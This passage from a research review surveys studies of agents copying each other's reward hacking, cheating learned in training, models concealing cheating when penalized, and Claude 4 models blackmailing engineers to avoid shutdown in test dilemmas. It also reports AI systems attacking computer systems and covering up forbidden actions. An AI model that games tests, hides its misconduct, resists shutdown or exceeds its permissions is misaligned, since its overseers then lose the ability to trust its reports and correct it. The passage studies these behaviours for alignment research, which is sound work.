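The experiments on tools provide less evidence about motives. Agents built a tool for a harmless task and then had to do a similar task that needed more care. They handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. For example, one agent took a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data and reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. This was poor judgment, but it does not suggest that the agent's aims had changed. Attention also mattered when agents considered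 software from the internet that contained hidden harmful code. One model rejected only 7.28% of the samples, but 69% when the researchers told it to check for danger first.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents can also change an agent's behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents copy one another's reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

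Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade getting around the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. In most experiments, software checked the work without a human or AI judge. It accepted any program that passed the visible tests, including one that cheated.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The models' weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same.

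Some agents cheated even without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams did so. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that work which passes the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who saw an empty record but did not receive the sentence.

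Models differed a great deal. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That is a good result, but a model that cheated in 3.5% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of not cheating in any of the 84. In a network of 256 agents, that rate would mean about nine cheaters. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting. Vaid mentions research by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

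Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them in the record still cheated. That rate is hard to interpret alone, because between 6% and 44% of agents cheated without seeing any example, depending on their instructions. The experiments that changed only the cheat's label are stronger evidence, and in those most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

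Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but still reveals the method. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better than labeling them, but nobody tried this in these experiments.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. In one experiment with no labels in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

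Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterward to 30% three rounds later, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Cheating can spread quickly in such a network because a few cheaters are visible to many agents. If 11% cheat and they are scattered at random, the chance that an agent has at least one cheating neighbor is:

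1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 50%

This behavior did not last long without an example. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem and 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The agents seem to have responded to what was in their context, without acquiring a lasting tendency to cheat.

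### Cheating learned in training

If a model earns rewards by cheating during training, the effects stay in its weights, so starting a new conversation does not remove them. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, November 2025). Vaid cites this paper and three other studies as evidence that reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones.

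Suppose a model learns to get around faulty tests in programming exercises, and later falsifies a safety report that has no tests. That trick would be useless there, so the model must have learned something broader, such as a habit of making work look finished. This is more worrying than copying a teammate.

Punishing the cheating can make matters worse. Vaid describes a 2026 study in which Mitrani Hadida and colleagues penalized only a model's final actions. The model learned to hide its cheating, and did so even on tasks it had not seen in training. This kind of result is to be expected if, as Byrnes argues, people can punish only the lies they catch. Fixing the grading before training starts is therefore safer. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which would help with both shared records and training.

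### Good behavior that carried over

Training can also spread good behavior to new situations. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this was largely due to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but the dilemmas required the models to act on their own with tools. In this unfamiliar setting, the models fell back on what they had learned from human writing, which includes many stories about AIs that behave badly.

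People chose the training data and changed the weights in these experiments, so the models were not learning on their own. The experiments measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model's main training ended before the original dilemmas were published, so it could not have recognized them from that publication.

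| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

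The advice was the most impressive because it looked least like the test, since the model was helping a person decide what to do and had no dilemma of its own. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step the rate was 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best on an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on such audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it can make a problem harder to detect without making the model much better.

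Training models on both documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and explained why the AI acted as it did.

The researchers then tested whether these gains would survive further learning by giving several versions of a smaller model more reinforcement learning. The versions that had been trained on the constitution kept their advantage. But this later training was also meant to make the models harmless, so it pushed toward the same behavior the researchers were testing. A better test would use later training that rewarded something else, such as profit or speed. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would reduce the risk that a model learns to reward hack in training that encourages it.

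### Lindsey's less hopeful assessment

Seven months later, in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both researchers work at Anthropic, and their statements conflict less than they seem to.

Lindsey describes what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after others had failed. In their own results, training on dilemmas like those in the test clearly generalized poorly. They also found that Claude behaved considerably worse when the AI in a dilemma had a different name, so the effects of its training were tied partly to the character called Claude.

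They also use "carrying over" to describe different degrees of change from the training situation. Giving advice is very different from acting in a fictional dilemma, but both present an obvious ethical choice. An agent trying to finish a long technical job may not notice that it faces one. Anthropic has applied its new methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A method can prevent nearly all blackmail in a test and still leave problems of this kind.

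Neither statement is about a system that keeps learning on its own. If people have to search for training whose effects carry over to new situations, and check those effects with separate audits, a system learning without people would need another way to detect that its good behavior had become limited to certain situations.

### What has changed when behavior gets worse

A system that starts behaving badly may never have had good motives that covered the new situation, rather than having acquired bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues concluded this about Claude 4. If the system did behave well in similar situations before, the change has at least four possible explanations, and researchers can test for each.

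| Explanation | What has happened | What researchers should see |
|---|---|---|
| Copied example | The system is following something in its current context | The behavior stops when they remove the example |
| Learned shortcut | The system has learned that some action usually earns a good score | The behavior fades when the action stops earning one |
| Lost training | Later learning has weakened an earlier habit | A little of the original training brings the habit back |
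| Changed motive | The system now pursues a different goal | It finds new ways to pursue the goal in unfamiliar settings, even at some cost to its score |

Most of the cheating in Vaid's experiments looks like copying. The customer service agent that gave too many refunds had learned a shortcut, as had the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers of its false claims. The agent that forgot to avoid phishing sites probably lost some of its training. The evidence that the Absolute Zero models lost training is weaker, because a little extra safety training restored only part of their safety.

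None of these experiments clearly shows that a model's motives changed. The most likely cases are models that learn to cheat in training and then misbehave on unrelated tasks, because neither a nearby example nor a useful shortcut explains that misbehavior.

The explanations matter because they call for different remedies. Deleting a file can stop a model from copying an example, but it would not reverse a change in motive. The harm may be just as great either way, though, and one problem can turn into another. If a company trained its next model on a shared record full of accepted cheats, a copied example could end up in that model's weights. Vaid considers it an open problem whether this would cause lasting misalignment.

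### Short tests and long learning

The experiments on self-changing agents lasted for 200 training steps, 100 customer requests, 20 revisions of a workflow or three rounds of note-taking. Vaid's networks ran for five rounds on each problem. Tests this short can show that good behavior is fragile, but they are much less able to show that it will last.

Rare events are one reason. A test of the customer service agent that ended at round 50 would have missed its collapse. Suppose that an experience capable of teaching a bad lesson comes along once in every 1,000 requests on average. The chance of getting through a test of 100 requests without one is:

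0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Over 10,000 requests, the agent would almost certainly have at least one. Gradual decline is easier to deal with, since a trend over 200 steps gives some warning of what may happen over 2,000.

Longer tests of the same kind would catch more rare events, but they might still miss what worries Byrnes. *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* compares the problem to how a person's values change over decades, rather than while answering one question. An agent that handles 10,000 refund requests gains a lot of experience but may not discover anything. The relevant measure is how many new ideas and options a learner has acquired since people last checked its motives.

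Byrnes thinks the story of Ev shows which direction the change might take. Many of the inventions that would surprise her satisfy innate drives more directly than anything that existed 100,000 years ago. He stresses that individuals often resist such inventions, and says he has no wish to take cocaine. But he thinks cultures tend to drift toward them as technology improves. If AI worked the same way, a one-month test of one copy could find nothing wrong even if a population of copies would slowly change over many generations.

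Tests also need updating as the system learns. Yang and colleagues note that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and that human evaluation does not scale, so they want automated evaluation to run throughout a system's life. This would help only if the evaluator recognized new kinds of misbehavior and its standards did not drift as the system changed.

Good results from today's models should still count as some evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Holding both views is reasonable if future systems will learn in ways that current ones do not. The worry would be harder to justify if systems kept their motives through a long period of real discovery.

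### A test of motives over months

An experiment could create such a period. Researchers would start with a model that does well on the best available tests of honesty, harmlessness and willingness to accept correction. They would put copies of it in a sealed simulation whose chemistry, technology and economy differ from the real world's, so that human writing would not contain the answers. The copies would keep changing their weights for several months and build on what they discovered.

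Researchers would divide the copies into four groups:

1. Some keep whatever changes lead to success in the simulation, with no human correction.
2. Some keep the changes that seem right to them, also without correction.
3. Some learn from success but receive regular correction from people, who see each major discovery before the copies use it.
4. Some do not learn at all, to show whether the tests themselves have become harder.

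Every few weeks, a separate team would study what the copies had invented and write new dilemmas that those inventions made possible. For example, if a group had discovered an easy way to influence what other inhabitants believe, the team would give its members a chance to gain by using it secretly. The dilemmas would come up during ordinary work, so the copies would have less reason to suspect a test. When a copy failed, researchers would run the checks for copied examples, shortcuts and lost training before concluding that its motives had changed.

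Both sides would have to write down their predictions before the experiment. Byrnes should expect the uncorrected copies that learn from success to become more ruthless as their options grow. The most optimistic view is that they will stay honest, because they learned early on what people want. Pope and others who expect people to remain involved could accept failures in that group, as long as the corrected copies did well. The argument would then be about whether people could keep correcting AI systems outside the experiment.

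The result would test Byrnes's claim only if the copies became much more capable and discovered things that opened up new choices. If they learned little, the claim would remain untested even if they stayed honest, and any dishonesty would most likely mean that they had lost their earlier training.

The experiment would also need many copies. If ten stayed honest, the true risk of failure per copy could still be as high as about 26%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the risk is 5%, researchers would need 59 copies in each group:

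1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

Those copies would have to learn separately, since a group that shares its discoveries could also share its mistakes.

A learner weak enough to study safely may not discover enough to settle the argument, while one that discovers whole new sciences may be too dangerous to leave uncorrected, even in a simulation. Researchers could start with a weak model in a small simulated world, and move to a richer world only after the first copies had kept their motives through discoveries that nobody had planned. Byrnes could still object that a language model is not the brain-like AI he has in mind, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with any new kind of learner before its developers let it run unattended.
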